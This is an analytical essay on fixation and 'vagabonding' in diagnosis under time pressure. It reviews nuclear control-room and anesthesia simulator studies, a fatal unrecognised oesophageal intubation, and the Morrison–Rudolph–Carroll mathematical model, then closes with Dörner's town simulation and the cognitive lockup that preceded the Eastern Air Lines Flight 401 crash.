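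The calculation assumes that the cues are independent once the cause is known, but often they are not. High temperature, high pressure and high level in the same drain tank may all reflect one flow of water. Counting them as three cues would then lead to revising the diagnosis too early, so it is correct to give the second and third readings less weight.

Checking a diagnosis is also different from switching to it. After two later cues, B still has only a 31 percent chance of being the cause, but that is enough to justify a quick, harmless test. Closing the block valve was usually such a test. One crew at the first plant suspected the relief valve but left the block valve open because the operator in charge feared it might not open again if they needed it. The quicker and safer a test is, the sooner someone should do it, whichever diagnosis is most likely at the time.

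The same reasoning applies to the simulator runs, although no one can put exact numbers on them. Falling level and pressure were about as likely with cooling alone as with cooling and a leak, so they should hardly have changed the odds of a leak. One crew at the second plant attributed them to cooling for nearly five minutes, then closed the block valve soon after an alarm showed a high level in the drain tank. The crew was justified in keeping its first diagnosis, and it revised that diagnosis promptly. Crew H kept its explanation even after a steam bubble had formed, which the out-of-service drain line could not account for. By this standard, Crew H was fixated, unless its members did not know what the bubble implied.

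### Biased people or a misleading problem?

People have long disagreed about whether to blame the observer or the task. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, recall that in 1796 the astronomer Maskelyne fired his assistant, Kinnebrook, because their observations differed. Another astronomer, Bessel, studied the case and found systematic factors that made such observations imprecise.

Failures on garden-path problems have the same two possible explanations. People may reason poorly, giving too much weight to early evidence and too little to what comes later. Or they may be using a sensible strategy that usually works but does not suit these rare problems. If biased reasoning is to blame, people need to learn to weigh evidence better. If the strategy fails only on certain problems, it makes more sense to teach people which faults look alike and give them displays that show the differences.

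At odds of 20 to 1, someone who settles on A after the early cue will be right in 20 of every 21 such incidents, so the strategy can work well. The runs at the second plant also suggest this, since the reasoning that misled two crews led five others to the correct decision. If that reasoning was biased, all seven crews were biased, including the five that were right.

Woods and colleagues hold more generally that the same factors produce both expertise and error. They doubt that biases found in college students doing artificial tasks explain much about disasters, particularly when the researchers have not studied any disasters in detail. Roth and colleagues' checklist for predicting operators' errors fits this view. It lists familiarity and recent experience both as factors that help operators reach the right explanation and as factors that lead them to a wrong one. Which effect they have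 depends on whether the familiar fault is the actual one. NRC's *Cognitive Basis for Human Reliability Analysis* (2016) also starts with functions that operators need for any task, such as noticing and understanding, and then covers how each can fail.

However, while a sensible strategy explains why people start with the wrong diagnosis, something else has to explain why some of them keep it. Crews M and E faced the same problem and saw the same symptoms, yet only Crew M solved it. The strategy also does not justify keeping A after the third contrary cue.

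Operators who give an alarm little weight may be biased, but they are not always wrong to do so. If they have seen many false alarms, they have good reason to discount the next one. To show that they discounted it too much, a researcher would need to know how often that alarm accompanies each fault. The simulator study did not measure this. It also recorded only what people said aloud, so it can't show how much weight they privately gave to a cue.

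A more direct experiment would remind people of cause B and test whether they then change their minds on time. If they do, they had only failed to think of it, as the strategy account predicts. If they still favor A after the third cue, they are giving the evidence too little weight. It would also be useful to present the same cues in a different order, to both people and language models, because the final odds should not change. The simulator runs hint that both kinds of failure occur. Crew E never seriously considered the relief valve. But of the 11 crews that faced the leak into the low-pressure circuit at the first plant, seven thought of the valves that the researchers meant the water to leak through. Only two of the seven asked anyone to check them, and most of the other five dismissed the idea because those valves were supposed to be shut.

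## Fixation in simulated anesthesia emergencies

The nuclear study had few crews available, and their emergencies lasted half an hour or more. Researchers can study the same problem on a smaller scale in anesthesia, where one doctor cares for a patient who may die within minutes.

The simulated patient is either a computer-controlled mannequin in an equipped operating room or a set of readings and controls on a screen. The designers choose the fault, so they know the true cause, and they decide when each symptom appears. *Assessment of Clinical Performance During Simulated Crises* (Gaba, Howard and colleagues, 1998) describes a scripted stomach operation on a patient with a history of angina. Nothing happens for five minutes. Over the next ten, the blood pressure and heart rate rise and the heart tracing shows a growing shortage of blood to the heart muscle. Every participant gets the same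 cues at about the same minute, and a video or computer log records what they do next. Schwid and O'Donnell (1992) write in *APSF Sponsored Simulator Research Aims at Reducing Errors* that real emergencies are too rare for this kind of study and that doctors keep poor records while dealing with one.

Woods and De Keyser, who had described the patterns of fixation, also studied anesthesia. *Meeting Targets Human Error in Anesthesia* (Gaba and Howard, 1991) reports on a three-day meeting in California where they discussed how to study anesthesiologists at work. De Keyser had interviewed and observed anesthesiologists, while Woods had analyzed experts' comments at hospital conferences on deaths and complications.

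### What the early experiments found

Gaba and DeAnda (1989), in *The response of anesthesia trainees to simulated critical incidents*, timed 19 residents (doctors training in the specialty) as they handled five scripted faults. The residents noticed a disconnected breathing circuit after 21 seconds on average and began to correct it quickly. They took 105 seconds to notice a breathing tube pushed so far that it fed only one lung, and 555 seconds to start correcting it. Much of the difficulty therefore came after they knew something was wrong. Slow correction is not necessarily fixation, though, since a doctor may spend the time testing one idea after another.

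The residents also ran into unscripted problems. DeAnda and Gaba (1990), in *Unplanned incidents during comprehensive anesthesia simulation*, found 132 such incidents in recordings of 19 simulations and attributed 27 to fixation errors and only four to equipment failures. The incidents attributed to fixation averaged about 1.4 per simulation, with none in some simulations and three in others.

Schwid and O'Donnell tested 30 anesthesiologists on a screen-based simulator: ten residents, ten university faculty and ten private practitioners. After two practice cases, they managed four cases with emergencies. One was anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction in which blood pressure can collapse. Sixty percent missed it, most often diagnosing an abnormally fast heart rhythm, a collapsed lung, or a heart with electrical activity but no pulse instead. Many assumed the patient's heart was racing because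 the anesthesia was too light, and gave more anesthetic without checking the blood pressure.

According to the abstract of *Anesthesiologists' management of simulated critical incidents* (1992), 63 percent of the subjects made at least one fixation error, meaning that they failed to revise a plan when the cues were inconsistent with it. Each subject faced four emergencies, so a 22 percent chance of fixating in each one would be enough to produce that figure if the errors were independent.

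Subjects who gathered more information during the anaphylaxis diagnosed it more often and made fewer treatment errors. The extra information may have helped them, or better doctors may also tend to gather more of it. But searching for the cause also interfered with treatment, as about 30 percent of subjects undertreated a dangerously low blood pressure while trying to explain it.

### What experience improved

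In Gaba and DeAnda's study, experience helped residents correct problems overall but did not significantly affect how soon they noticed them. Individuals varied so much that experience had no significant effect on the correction of any fault taken alone. In *Role of experience in the response to simulated critical incidents*, DeAnda and Gaba (1991) gave the same faults to eight experienced anesthesiologists. They tended to react faster than the residents, but not significantly faster than those in their second year, and they still made unplanned errors. With only eight experienced participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

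Schwid and O'Donnell found one clear benefit of experience. In one of their simulated emergencies, the breathing tube was in the esophagus instead of the windpipe, so the monitor showed no exhaled carbon dioxide. All 20 experienced anesthesiologists recognized that the tube was misplaced, but two of the ten residents did not. One blamed severe bronchospasm, a narrowing of the airways, and the other decided that the monitor was broken.

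In cardiac arrest, by contrast, recent practice mattered a great deal. Among anesthesiologists who had taken a resuscitation course in the previous six months, 71 percent followed the guidelines. No one who had last taken a course more than two years earlier, or had never taken one, managed even the first few steps. Some apparent errors of judgment in an emergency may therefore happen because people have forgotten the procedure.

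### Thirty-nine residents and a blocked breathing tube

Jenny Rudolph ran the most informative of these experiments for the dissertation *Into the big muddy and out again* (2003). The participants were 39 advanced anesthesia residents from several teaching hospitals in required simulator training.

*The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008) describes the scenario. The resident takes over the anesthesia of a 29-year-old woman who urgently needs her appendix out. Soon her blood oxygen begins to fall because mucus she coughed into the breathing tube has partly blocked it, and too little air gets through to keep her alive. The resident might reasonably suspect an asthma attack, a collapsed lung or too little of the drug that paralyzes her muscles, but there is evidence against each, and treating them brings no lasting improvement. If nobody clears the tube, her heart may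 stop.

Residents learn about blocked breathing tubes in training, and there is a standard way to check for one. Bohringer and Vo (2024), in *Airway Obstruction during Anterior Cervical Spine Surgery*, advise disconnecting the ventilator and squeezing air in by hand from a separate bag. If the lungs are still hard to fill, the problem is in the breathing tube or beyond it. The doctor can push a suction tube down the breathing tube to see whether it is clear, or replace the breathing tube. If that doesn't help, severe bronchospasm or a collapsed lung becomes more likely.

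Rudolph kept track of what the residents said about their diagnoses, tests and treatments as they worked, and went over the video with them afterwards. Nine of the 39 made the correct diagnosis. Rudolph sorted the residents into four modes of problem-solving:

| | Stalled | Fixated | Vagabonding | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of residents | 2 | 11 | 17 | 9 |
| Number who cleared the blockage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
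| Different diagnoses considered (average) | 1.5 | 3.8 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| Times they considered their favorite diagnosis (average) | 3.0 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Different treatment steps for a diagnosis (average) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.6 |

The two stalled residents could not put the signs together into a diagnosis they could act on. They learned very little about what was wrong because they took so few actions.

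The 11 fixated residents quickly settled on a plausible wrong diagnosis. Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll (2007), in *Modeling the Dynamics of Time-pressured Diagnostic Sensemaking*, report that most of them repeated a single treatment instead of moving on to the next step, and took the results as support for what they already believed. This is the "this and nothing else" pattern. The residents could think of alternatives, since they considered nearly four diagnoses on average, but they looked at these briefly and went back to their favorite.

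Vagabonding was more common than fixation. The 17 residents in this group considered six diagnoses on average, more than the other residents, but rarely took more than one or two steps to test any of them. In the most common sequence, the correct diagnosis, a mucus plug, came fourth, so some of these residents probably thought of it and dropped it. If so, urging them to keep an open mind would not have helped.

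The nine adaptive residents considered almost as many diagnoses as the vagabonds, but took more than twice as many steps with each. A resident who suspects bronchospasm, for example, might give a drug to open the airways, then a stronger one, and abandon the diagnosis when neither has a lasting effect. The treatments worked as tests, because each failure gave the resident a reason to consider another diagnosis. Adaptive residents also returned to their favorite diagnosis about as often as vagabonds did, so the two groups differed in how far they pursued each diagnosis. Morrison and colleagues later turned these findings into a mathematical model in *The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving* (2009).

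It is less certain that following through on each idea caused the success. A resident who has thought of the mucus plug has several obvious next steps, such as passing a suction tube and changing the breathing tube, so a high count of steps may partly result from having the right diagnosis. Rudolph also derived the four modes from the 39 performances that the table compares and used diagnoses and steps to tell them apart, so the differences in those measures are unsurprising. The outcome is better evidence, because seven of nine adaptive residents cleared the tube and none of the other 30 did. But a researcher who knows which residents succeeded may judge their reasoning to be more orderly. The study needs to be repeated with raters who classify new residents from recordings that stop before the outcome.

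Rudolph concluded that the failures came from limits in how well the residents reflected, communicated and monitored their own thinking, not from weak technical knowledge. That is plausible for residents at this stage, though someone who knows the steps in a classroom may not recall them while a patient's oxygen is falling.

### Does a misleading start cause fixation?

Ferreira, Bishop and Gopalan (2025), in *The impact of the framing effect on performance*, used the same fault to test whether fixation comes from what doctors are first told. They gave 34 South African doctors with recent diplomas in anesthesia a written handover about a patient whose breathing tube would become blocked. Half read that the patient had been healthy, and the other half that the patient had poorly controlled asthma.

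The median time to the correct diagnosis was 240 seconds in both groups, but the scenario ended 240 seconds after the patient's oxygen began to fall. At least half of each group must therefore have run out of time, so the medians could hardly show a difference between the groups.

In their final answers, nine of the 17 doctors who had read about asthma named bronchospasm as their leading diagnosis, as did eight of the 17 who had not. The examiners thought that participants fixated on one diagnosis whichever handover they had read. Apparently the signs themselves, a silent chest and high airway pressure, were enough to suggest bronchospasm. Only 13 of the 34 removed the blocked tube, the step that would have saved the patient. Ferreira and colleagues suspect that doctors were reluctant to remove it whatever the scenario. This reluctance is understandable because a patient under anesthesia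 depends on the tube, but some doctors may have kept a diagnosis partly because the alternative called for a frightening step.

An explicit wrong diagnosis had a much larger effect in an experiment outside anesthesia. In *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021) had participants assess a simulated patient with a heart attack. Some heard from the patient that the family doctor suspected a blood clot in the lungs, while others heard only that it was an emergency. The wrong suggestion cut correct diagnoses from 95 to 65 percent among 44 physicians and from 92 to 27 percent among medical students. Students who could list the typical symptoms of a heart attack on a questionnaire were no more likely to ask the patient about them, which fits Rudolph's view that lack of knowledge was not the main problem.

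This was anchoring, and it may not have lasted long enough to become fixation. The participants had five minutes, and 21 of the 23 misled physicians either made the right diagnosis or ordered the heart tracing that would probably have revealed it. The physician trial ended early because the difference was already large, and trials that end for this reason tend to overestimate effects.

Researchers sometimes use "fixation" for something other than a wrong diagnosis. Biot, Sanoussi and Marechal (2024), in *Assessment of the Impact of Technical Incidents in Critical Situations*, ran ten sessions in which a small team treated an infant mannequin with a blocked breathing tube. In five of them, the ventilator's oxygen supply was also disconnected. The median time to remove the tube was 223 seconds in those five sessions, compared with 94 seconds in the others. Biot and colleagues call this delay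 a fixation error, but it is closer to cognitive lockup, because the teams were busy with a second, real fault.

### How coders decide that someone fixated

The rates in these studies are hard to compare. Eleven of Rudolph's 39 residents, or 28 percent, fixated in one scenario. Schwid and O'Donnell's 63 percent covers four emergencies, and DeAnda and Gaba's 20.5 percent is a share of incidents. The definitions of fixation also differ. Rudolph required a pattern that ran through the whole performance, whereas Schwid and O'Donnell's definition includes failing to revise a single plan.

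Reviewers who use looser criteria find higher rates of error. In *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, two critical-care specialists reviewed how doctors in their first year after medical school handled simulated emergencies. Using a questionnaire with rating scales and what the doctors said aloud, they found anchoring in 75.7 percent of performances and premature closure in 78.6 percent. Rates this high raise the question of what the reviewers would have counted as a performance without these errors.

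Raters agree much more about what people did than about which biases they showed. In Meyer and colleagues' study, two raters recorded which questions participants asked and which measures they took, and the raters' agreement was at least 0.94, where 1 is perfect. In Zwaan's study, physicians named the biases in written cases and agreed barely more often than expected by chance. Repeated treatments, untested alternatives and time spent on one diagnosis are therefore better evidence of fixation than an impression of someone's state of mind.

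Hindsight is still a problem because the coders know which fault was scripted. Having doctors think aloud helps, since it shows which explanation they were acting on before the outcome was clear. But doctors under pressure may fall silent just as they are changing their minds.

### A real operation with the tube in the wrong place

On August 18, 2020, Glenda Logsdail, a healthy 61-year-old, went to an English hospital with appendicitis. *Glenda Logsdail Prevention of future deaths report* (Cummings, 2021) gives the coroner's account. A theater practitioner tried to insert the breathing tube as an impromptu training exercise and failed. The consultant anesthetist then put the tube into the esophagus without realizing it. Three minutes later, Logsdail was severely short of oxygen, according to the Association of Anaesthetists' *Unrecognised oesophageal intubation*. The consultant diagnosed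 anaphylaxis and kept that diagnosis even though treating it did not help. The consultant later told the coroner of becoming "more and more fixated" on it.

Logsdail's heart stopped at 15:00. Eleven minutes later a second consultant, who had come to help, recognized the mistake and placed a tube correctly. Her heart restarted, but she had suffered irreversible brain damage and died five days later.

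This case meets both criteria for fixation more clearly than most. The diagnosis persisted, and a carbon dioxide monitor was running throughout. A flat trace should have made anyone suspect a problem with the breathing tube, but the coroner found no evidence that anyone checked the trace as Logsdail got worse. The anaphylaxis treatment also failed, which was a second cue. The consultant's testimony makes the judgment that this was fixation less dependent on hindsight.

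Logsdail's consultant diagnosed anaphylaxis in a patient who didn't have it, whereas most of Schwid and O'Donnell's subjects missed it. Training doctors to consider anaphylaxis sooner would have helped those subjects, but it might have made an error like the consultant's more likely. A check that distinguishes the two conditions, such as looking at the carbon dioxide trace, helps prevent both errors.

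The comparison also shows the limits of a good simulator result. Every experienced anesthesiologist in Schwid and O'Donnell's study recognized a tube in the esophagus, but they were sitting at a screen and expecting trouble. Schwid and O'Donnell acknowledge that vigilance may improve performance and that an unrealistic setting may harm it. But they argue that the use of a simulator cannot explain errors such as misreading an absent carbon dioxide trace, and Logsdail's death suggests they were right to take such errors seriously.

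Simulations that test one doctor at a time can also miss how a diagnosis spreads from one doctor to another. The coroner described the consultant as mild-mannered but so certain that colleagues found it hard to consider anything else. A junior doctor missed the flat trace because they were looking at the wrong monitor, the Jersey Evening Post reported from the inquest. A more experienced colleague asked whether the tube was in the right place but did not pursue the question, trusting that a senior anesthetist would have followed the rules. Newcomers can correct a fixated doctor, as the second consultant did here and another did in a similar case described in *Joseph Parker* (Voisin, 2024), but they are much less likely to do so if they defer to the person in charge.

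Simulations can show how trained doctors fixate but, like the nuclear simulations, they are weak evidence of how often doctors fixate in real life. Records of real incidents are weak evidence of this too. Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues (2016), in *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases*, had two experts review reports from a German incident database. The experts judged that people had failed to perceive something in 38 percent of the cases and had misunderstood the situation in 31.5 percent. Fixation can lead to either error, but so can inexperience or a badly placed screen, and the database contains only incidents that someone chose to report.

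## A model of fixation and of jumping between diagnoses

Most of Rudolph's 39 residents either fixated on a wrong diagnosis or jumped from one diagnosis to the next. *The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving* (Rudolph, Morrison and Carroll, 2009) presents a mathematical model that can produce either failure, depending on the value of a single number. That number sets how quickly a doctor stops considering evidence as confidence grows. Morrison and colleagues printed every equation and setting in a 2007 draft, so readers can solve the model again and check the claims made about it.

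A simulated doctor starts with a wrong diagnosis and gives it a plausibility of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the fourth diagnosis in the sequence is right. The simulation lasts 25 minutes, about as long as the residents' emergency.

### The equations

Three things happen at once in the model: the doctor carries out tests, interprets the results, and thinks of an alternative. Let A be the fraction of the tests and treatments for the current diagnosis that the doctor has finished. It grows at the rate

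dA/dt = (1 − A) / 8

The doctor works at a rate of one eighth of the remaining steps per minute, so progress gradually slows. After eight minutes the doctor has finished 63 percent of the steps.

The finished steps produce cues, which the model sums up in one number:

C = S + A × (K − S)

S is the plausibility the diagnosis had when the doctor took it up. K is 1 if the diagnosis is right and 0 if it is wrong. Before the first test, the cues give the doctor no reason to change their mind. Once every test is done, the cues show whether the diagnosis is right.

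How much the doctor heeds the cues depends on P, the current plausibility of the leading diagnosis:

W = (1 − P)^γ

W is the weight the doctor gives to cues. It shrinks as the doctor becomes more confident, and the exponent γ (gamma) sets how fast. At γ = 0 the doctor always gives the cues full weight. At γ = 1 a doctor who is 90 percent confident gives them a weight of 0.1.

The doctor then forms a new assessment, N, and moves toward it:

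N = C × W + (1 − W)

dP/dt = (N − P) / 2

N is a weighted average of what the cues indicate and the number 1, which stands for complete belief in the diagnosis. Any weight taken off the cues is added to the 1. The 2 is the time constant, in minutes, with which the doctor closes the gap between the old assessment and the new one, which is much faster than new test results come in.

Meanwhile an alternative diagnosis gains plausibility, Q:

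dQ/dt = m × (1 − Q) / 4

Here m is 1 when P is 0.5 or less and 2 × (1 − P) when P is higher, so a confident doctor develops alternatives slowly. When Q exceeds P, the alternative becomes the leading diagnosis and keeps its plausibility. The doctor starts the tests for that diagnosis from the beginning, and the plausibility of a new alternative starts growing from zero.

Oddly, Q grows without any evidence in its favor. Morrison and colleagues explain in a 2008 draft that another explanation becomes more attractive while the patient's problem remains unsolved. That is reasonable if the treatment is failing, but less so if the diagnosis is right and the patient is getting better. The model does not track the patient's condition.

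### When no evidence can lower confidence

Morrison and colleagues produce fixation by setting γ to 1. The weight on cues is then 1 − P, and the new assessment becomes C × (1 − P) + P. Subtracting P and dividing by 2 leaves

dP/dt = C × (1 − P) / 2

C and 1 − P are never negative, so P can never fall. If a doctor gives a wrong diagnosis a plausibility of 0.8 and the cues have dropped to 0.1, the cues get a weight of 0.2, so the new assessment is 0.02 + 0.80, or 0.82. The doctor has become slightly more confident after seeing strong evidence against the diagnosis. This is a stronger bias than the discounting in the earlier odds table, where each contrary cue still lowered confidence a little.

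For the wrong first diagnosis, the cues fall from 0.5 toward zero as C = 0.5 × e^(−t/8), where t is the time in minutes. The solution is

P = 1 − 0.5 × exp[−2 × (1 − e^(−t/8))]

P reaches 0.80 after five minutes and 0.93 after 25. By then the doctor has finished 96 percent of the tests, and the cues are at 0.02, which is nearly the strongest possible evidence against the current diagnosis. The alternative has risen to 0.84, which is not enough to replace it.

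Morrison and colleagues write that this doctor is completely confident and always prefers the first diagnosis. "Always" is too strong, because in their printed equations P levels off at about 0.932 while Q keeps rising toward 1, so the alternative wins around minute 50. The second wrong diagnosis then starts at 0.93 and, by the same equations, would last more than five days. None of this would help a patient who is running out of oxygen, so the doctor is still fixated for practical purposes.

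The same goes for their statement that neither faster testing nor faster development of alternatives makes a difference when the bias is this strong. If the doctor tests twice as fast, they drop the first diagnosis around minute 13 instead of minute 50. If the doctor develops alternatives twice as fast, this happens around minute 6. In both cases, though, the doctor is still stuck on the second wrong diagnosis at minute 25 and has not solved the case.

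### Dropping the right diagnosis

Morrison and colleagues produce vagabonding by lowering γ to 0.15 and changing nothing else. The doctor now gives the cues a high weight, 0.9 when P is 0.5, and drops each of the first three diagnoses after two or three minutes. All three are wrong, so the doctor is doing well up to this point.

The correct diagnosis becomes the leading one about seven and a half minutes in, with a plausibility of 0.45. The first test results support it, and its plausibility rises to 0.64 by minute 12. Its plausibility is still rising when the alternative, which has no evidence behind it, overtakes it. By then the doctor has finished a little over 40 percent of the tests that would have settled the matter. From then on the doctor moves from one wrong diagnosis to another, and is on the ninth at minute 25.

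In the adaptive setting, γ is 0.5. Confidence in the first diagnosis rises to 0.58 in about three minutes because the doctor interprets results faster than tests can produce them. Results that contradict the diagnosis then lower confidence in it, and the alternative overtakes it just before minute 4. The early rise, which Morrison and colleagues call a honeymoon, gives the doctor time to learn something about each diagnosis before leaving it. The correct diagnosis arrives at minute 15 and gets the same early rise, but this time the results confirm it, and P reaches 0.96 by minute 25.

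The table gives these results along with solutions of the same equations for two settings in between.

| | γ = 0.15 | γ = 0.25 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.75 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on cues when P is 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Minute when the first diagnosis falls | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 6.5 | about 50 |
| Minute when the correct diagnosis takes over | 7.5 | 8.6 | 15.2 | after 25 | after 25 |
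| Leading diagnosis at minute 25 | ninth (wrong) | fourth (correct) | fourth (correct) | third (wrong) | first (wrong) |

Faster testing can also keep the vagabond on the correct diagnosis, without any change in bias. Morrison and colleagues ran 11 simulations at γ = 0.15, varying the time constant for testing from one to 16 minutes. The doctor kept the correct diagnosis when the constant was below about seven minutes and dropped it when the constant was longer. Solving the equations again gives the same boundary. Faster tests help because the confirming results arrive before the alternative catches up. The weaker the bias, the faster the tests have to be, and a doctor who develops alternatives very quickly needs fast tests even with a somewhat stronger bias.

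Doctors cannot always test faster, because a drug takes time to act and someone may have to fetch equipment. The seven-minute figure depends on this model and its other settings, so it is no guide to how long a real doctor may take.

### How much persistence is enough?

Morrison and colleagues conclude from these results that "a little bit of fixation is essential" when the early cues are ambiguous. They use "fixation" loosely, to mean persistence while the tests are still under way. The model still supports their conclusion, because the doctor at γ = 0.15 fails for lack of persistence, despite having the right answer and paying close attention.

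The word "essential", which the 2008 draft also uses, is too strong. The abstract *From the Archives*, which summarizes the published article, calls confirmation bias "helpful" instead. The equations support the weaker word. With no bias (γ = 0) and a time constant of one minute for testing, the doctor finds the correct diagnosis and keeps it. Persistence compensates for evidence that arrives slowly, so a doctor who gets results at once doesn't need it.

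Morrison and colleagues also warn that successful training against fixation may push doctors into vagabonding. In the model, such training would lower γ, and lowering it from 1 to 0.15 does replace fixation with vagabonding. But the doctor solves the case at both 0.5 and 0.25, and reaches the correct diagnosis sooner at 0.25. Training would therefore have to lower γ much too far to harm a doctor who began at 1.

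The warning makes more sense for a group. In Rudolph's study, vagabonds outnumbered fixated residents by 17 to 11. A lecture urging all 39 residents to question their first idea might have helped the 11, but it would have made the 17 jump between diagnoses even more. We don't know whether training has this effect, because the warning comes from the simulation and Morrison and colleagues have no data on doctors who had such training.

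They expect vagabonding to be most likely when the situation is urgent, the stakes are high, information comes slowly and many explanations are plausible, especially if the doctor is inexperienced. They suggest that doctors should develop alternatives more slowly, act more confidently and hold the leading diagnosis more firmly. Holding it more firmly is risky because the doctor doesn't know whether it is right. Testing faster is safer advice because it rescues the vagabonding doctor and at least gets the fixated doctor off the first wrong diagnosis, and nobody has to know beforehand whether a doctor will vagabond or fixate.

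### Dörner's town

The idea of vagabonding came from experiments on government. Dörner (1983), in *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität* ("thinking and acting in uncertainty and complexity"), describes how his group had people run Lohhausen, a small central European town simulated on a computer. Participants learned of many problems at once, such as youth unemployment, poor transport links and a swimming pool that needed new tiles. They could ask questions and take any measures they liked, and the computer calculated the consequences.

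Dörner found that the most successful participants stayed with a topic longer than the least successful, went into detail and came back to the topic after a digression. The least successful either switched topics rapidly, which Dörner called vagabonding thematically, or became absorbed in details. Many worked like a repair service, attending to the most conspicuous problem until a more conspicuous one turned up. The least successful participants also took fewer measures toward each goal, much as Rudolph's vagabonds took few steps with each diagnosis.

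Neither intelligence nor field of study explained who did well. Still, comparing only the two extremes makes the contrast look sharper than it would among all participants. Some people may also have jumped between problems because their town was already failing, which would make the jumping partly a result of their poor performance.

Encystment, or getting lost in details, means dealing with a small part of a problem at length while neglecting the main parts. *Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making* (Dörner and Güss, 2022) traces the term to *On the difficulties people have in dealing with complexity* (Dörner, 1980). Encystment is not quite the same as fixation on a diagnosis, because someone who spends an afternoon on the swimming pool may hold no false belief about the town.

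Dörner and Güss watched managers and students work on three other simulations and described 24 kinds of error. One of these errors is closer to fixation. A team running a chocolate company correctly diagnosed a shortage of orders and took measures that raised sales. When sales of one product fell later, the team assumed the same cause and repeated its measures, but this time the cause was a shortage of sales representatives. Other groups, who had three hours for a different simulation, spent 90 minutes gathering information before they decided anything, which resembles Rudolph's stalled residents. Dörner and Güss do not say how common any of these errors were.

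Dörner's own model gives a different explanation from the later one. In it, a person's intentions compete for control of what the person does next. The pressure to act on an intention rises as its deadline approaches and falls if the work goes badly. People who expect their efforts to be effective work steadily through their problems, while those with low expectations jump between problems or become absorbed in trivial ones. Dörner adds that people who feel helpless cling to what they already believe, even when their experience contradicts it.

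Dörner attributes both fixation and jumping between diagnoses to too little confidence, whereas Morrison and colleagues attribute fixation to too much. The two accounts may be compatible, because Dörner means confidence in one's own ability and Morrison and colleagues mean confidence in a diagnosis. A frightened doctor could easily cling to a diagnosis because they doubt their own ability. If so, shaking the doctor's self-confidence would make the fixation worse. Dörner said in 1983 that it remained to be seen whether his model could predict what people do.

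### Testing the model on something new

Morrison and colleagues started from Rudolph's four modes and adjusted the later model until its simulations resembled them, so the resemblance is not evidence that the model is right. They found that earlier research did not specify the exact relation between plausibility and the weight on cues, so they inferred one from the behavior of the same residents. Then, for each mode, they picked the value of γ that produced it.

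In the 2008 draft, they acknowledge that slower development of alternatives can also produce fixation, with no change in bias, and that there is "too little data and too many ways to model" such a situation. They also tried moving the correct diagnosis earlier or later, allowing two correct diagnoses, and making the wrong ones partly right. The main results held up, so they do not depend on those particular assumptions, but this does not show that the model is right.

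The model does not do especially well in a rough check against Rudolph's figures. The standard procedures for the residents' most common diagnoses had about four steps. The simulated fixated doctor completes nearly all of them for the wrong diagnosis and ignores the results, while the real fixated residents completed only two on average. The residents may have fixated more because they produced little contrary evidence than because they dismissed it. If so, getting them to take the next step would help more than teaching them to weigh evidence differently.

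The model only loosely matches the number of diagnoses residents considered. In 25 minutes, the simulated vagabond, adaptive and fixated doctors go through nine, four and one leading diagnoses, while the corresponding residents considered 6.1, 5.0 and 3.8 on average. The order is the same, and the counts are not entirely comparable because a resident could briefly consider a diagnosis without ever adopting it. But the simulated doctors can never return to a diagnosis they have dropped, whereas residents in all three groups repeatedly returned to their favorites.

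Better evidence would come from behavior the model was not built to match. An experimenter could stop the simulated operation every two minutes and ask residents how likely they think each diagnosis is. If fixated residents become less sure as the bad results come in, γ = 1 is the wrong description of them, even if they never change their diagnosis. The questions might prompt some residents to reconsider, so the study would need a comparison group that nobody interrupts. The experimenter could also use the ratings to estimate each resident's γ in one emergency and predict how that resident will handle a different one. If the estimates don't predict this, γ describes only how the resident behaved in the first emergency.

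The model's most distinctive prediction is that getting test results faster should make residents less likely to abandon the correct diagnosis once they have thought of it. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning half the residents to get results quickly and the rest to get the same results after a delay. An explanation based only on missing knowledge gives no obvious reason to expect a difference between the groups. A trial of training against fixation could test the model's other main claim, provided the researchers count how many residents drop a correct diagnosis as well as how many keep a wrong one. Researchers also need both counts when they test language models, which can switch too early as well.

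## Staying on one fault while a second develops

Rudolph's residents each had one fault to find. If a second fault develops before the first is fixed, people can diagnose the first correctly and still fail because they don't deal with the second until they have fixed the first. This is called cognitive lockup. A colleague who checked the first diagnosis would only confirm it. An AI agent that keeps following its first clue runs the same risk, even if the clue is genuine.

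*Failure to switch tasks due to cognitive lockup in airline pilots* (Singh, 2025) describes a scenario from HUMAN, a European project on cockpit errors. A pilot is watching a thunderstorm near the destination when an engine fails. The pilot recognizes the failure but goes on watching the storm for a while. The storm is a real problem, and the pilot understands it correctly. The lockup is the delay between recognizing the engine failure and responding to it.

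### A burned-out light

The best-known example is Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, which crashed near Miami on the night of December 29, 1972. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973), the trouble began during the approach, when the green light that shows the nose wheel is down and locked failed to come on. The crew broke off the landing and climbed to 2,000 feet, and the captain told the first officer to engage the autopilot. The first officer took out the light's lens assembly, which jammed when he tried to put it back. The captain sent the second officer to a bay below the cockpit to check the nose gear through an optical sight.

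At 11:37 p.m. the plane dropped about 100 feet. The captain may have pushed on the control wheel while turning to speak to the second officer, which could have switched off the autopilot's altitude hold. Nobody responded to the loss of height for about 30 seconds. By then a controller had asked for a new heading, so the first officer had to attend to the autopilot panel.

 

The final descent began 160 seconds before the crash, when one or both pilots reduced power, probably to correct the airspeed. At 11:40:38 a half-second chime signaled that the plane was 250 feet off its selected altitude, but nobody mentioned it. A minute later a controller saw a reading of 900 feet on the radar display. Such readings were sometimes briefly wrong, so the controller only asked how things were "comin' along out there." The crew asked to turn back toward the airport. At 11:42:05 the first officer said,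 "We did something to the altitude," and seven seconds later the plane hit the ground. Of the 176 people aboard, 99 died in the crash and two more died later of their injuries.

The investigators found nothing wrong with the plane before impact except that both bulbs in the light had burned out. So the crew had spent its last four minutes on a real but trivial fault.

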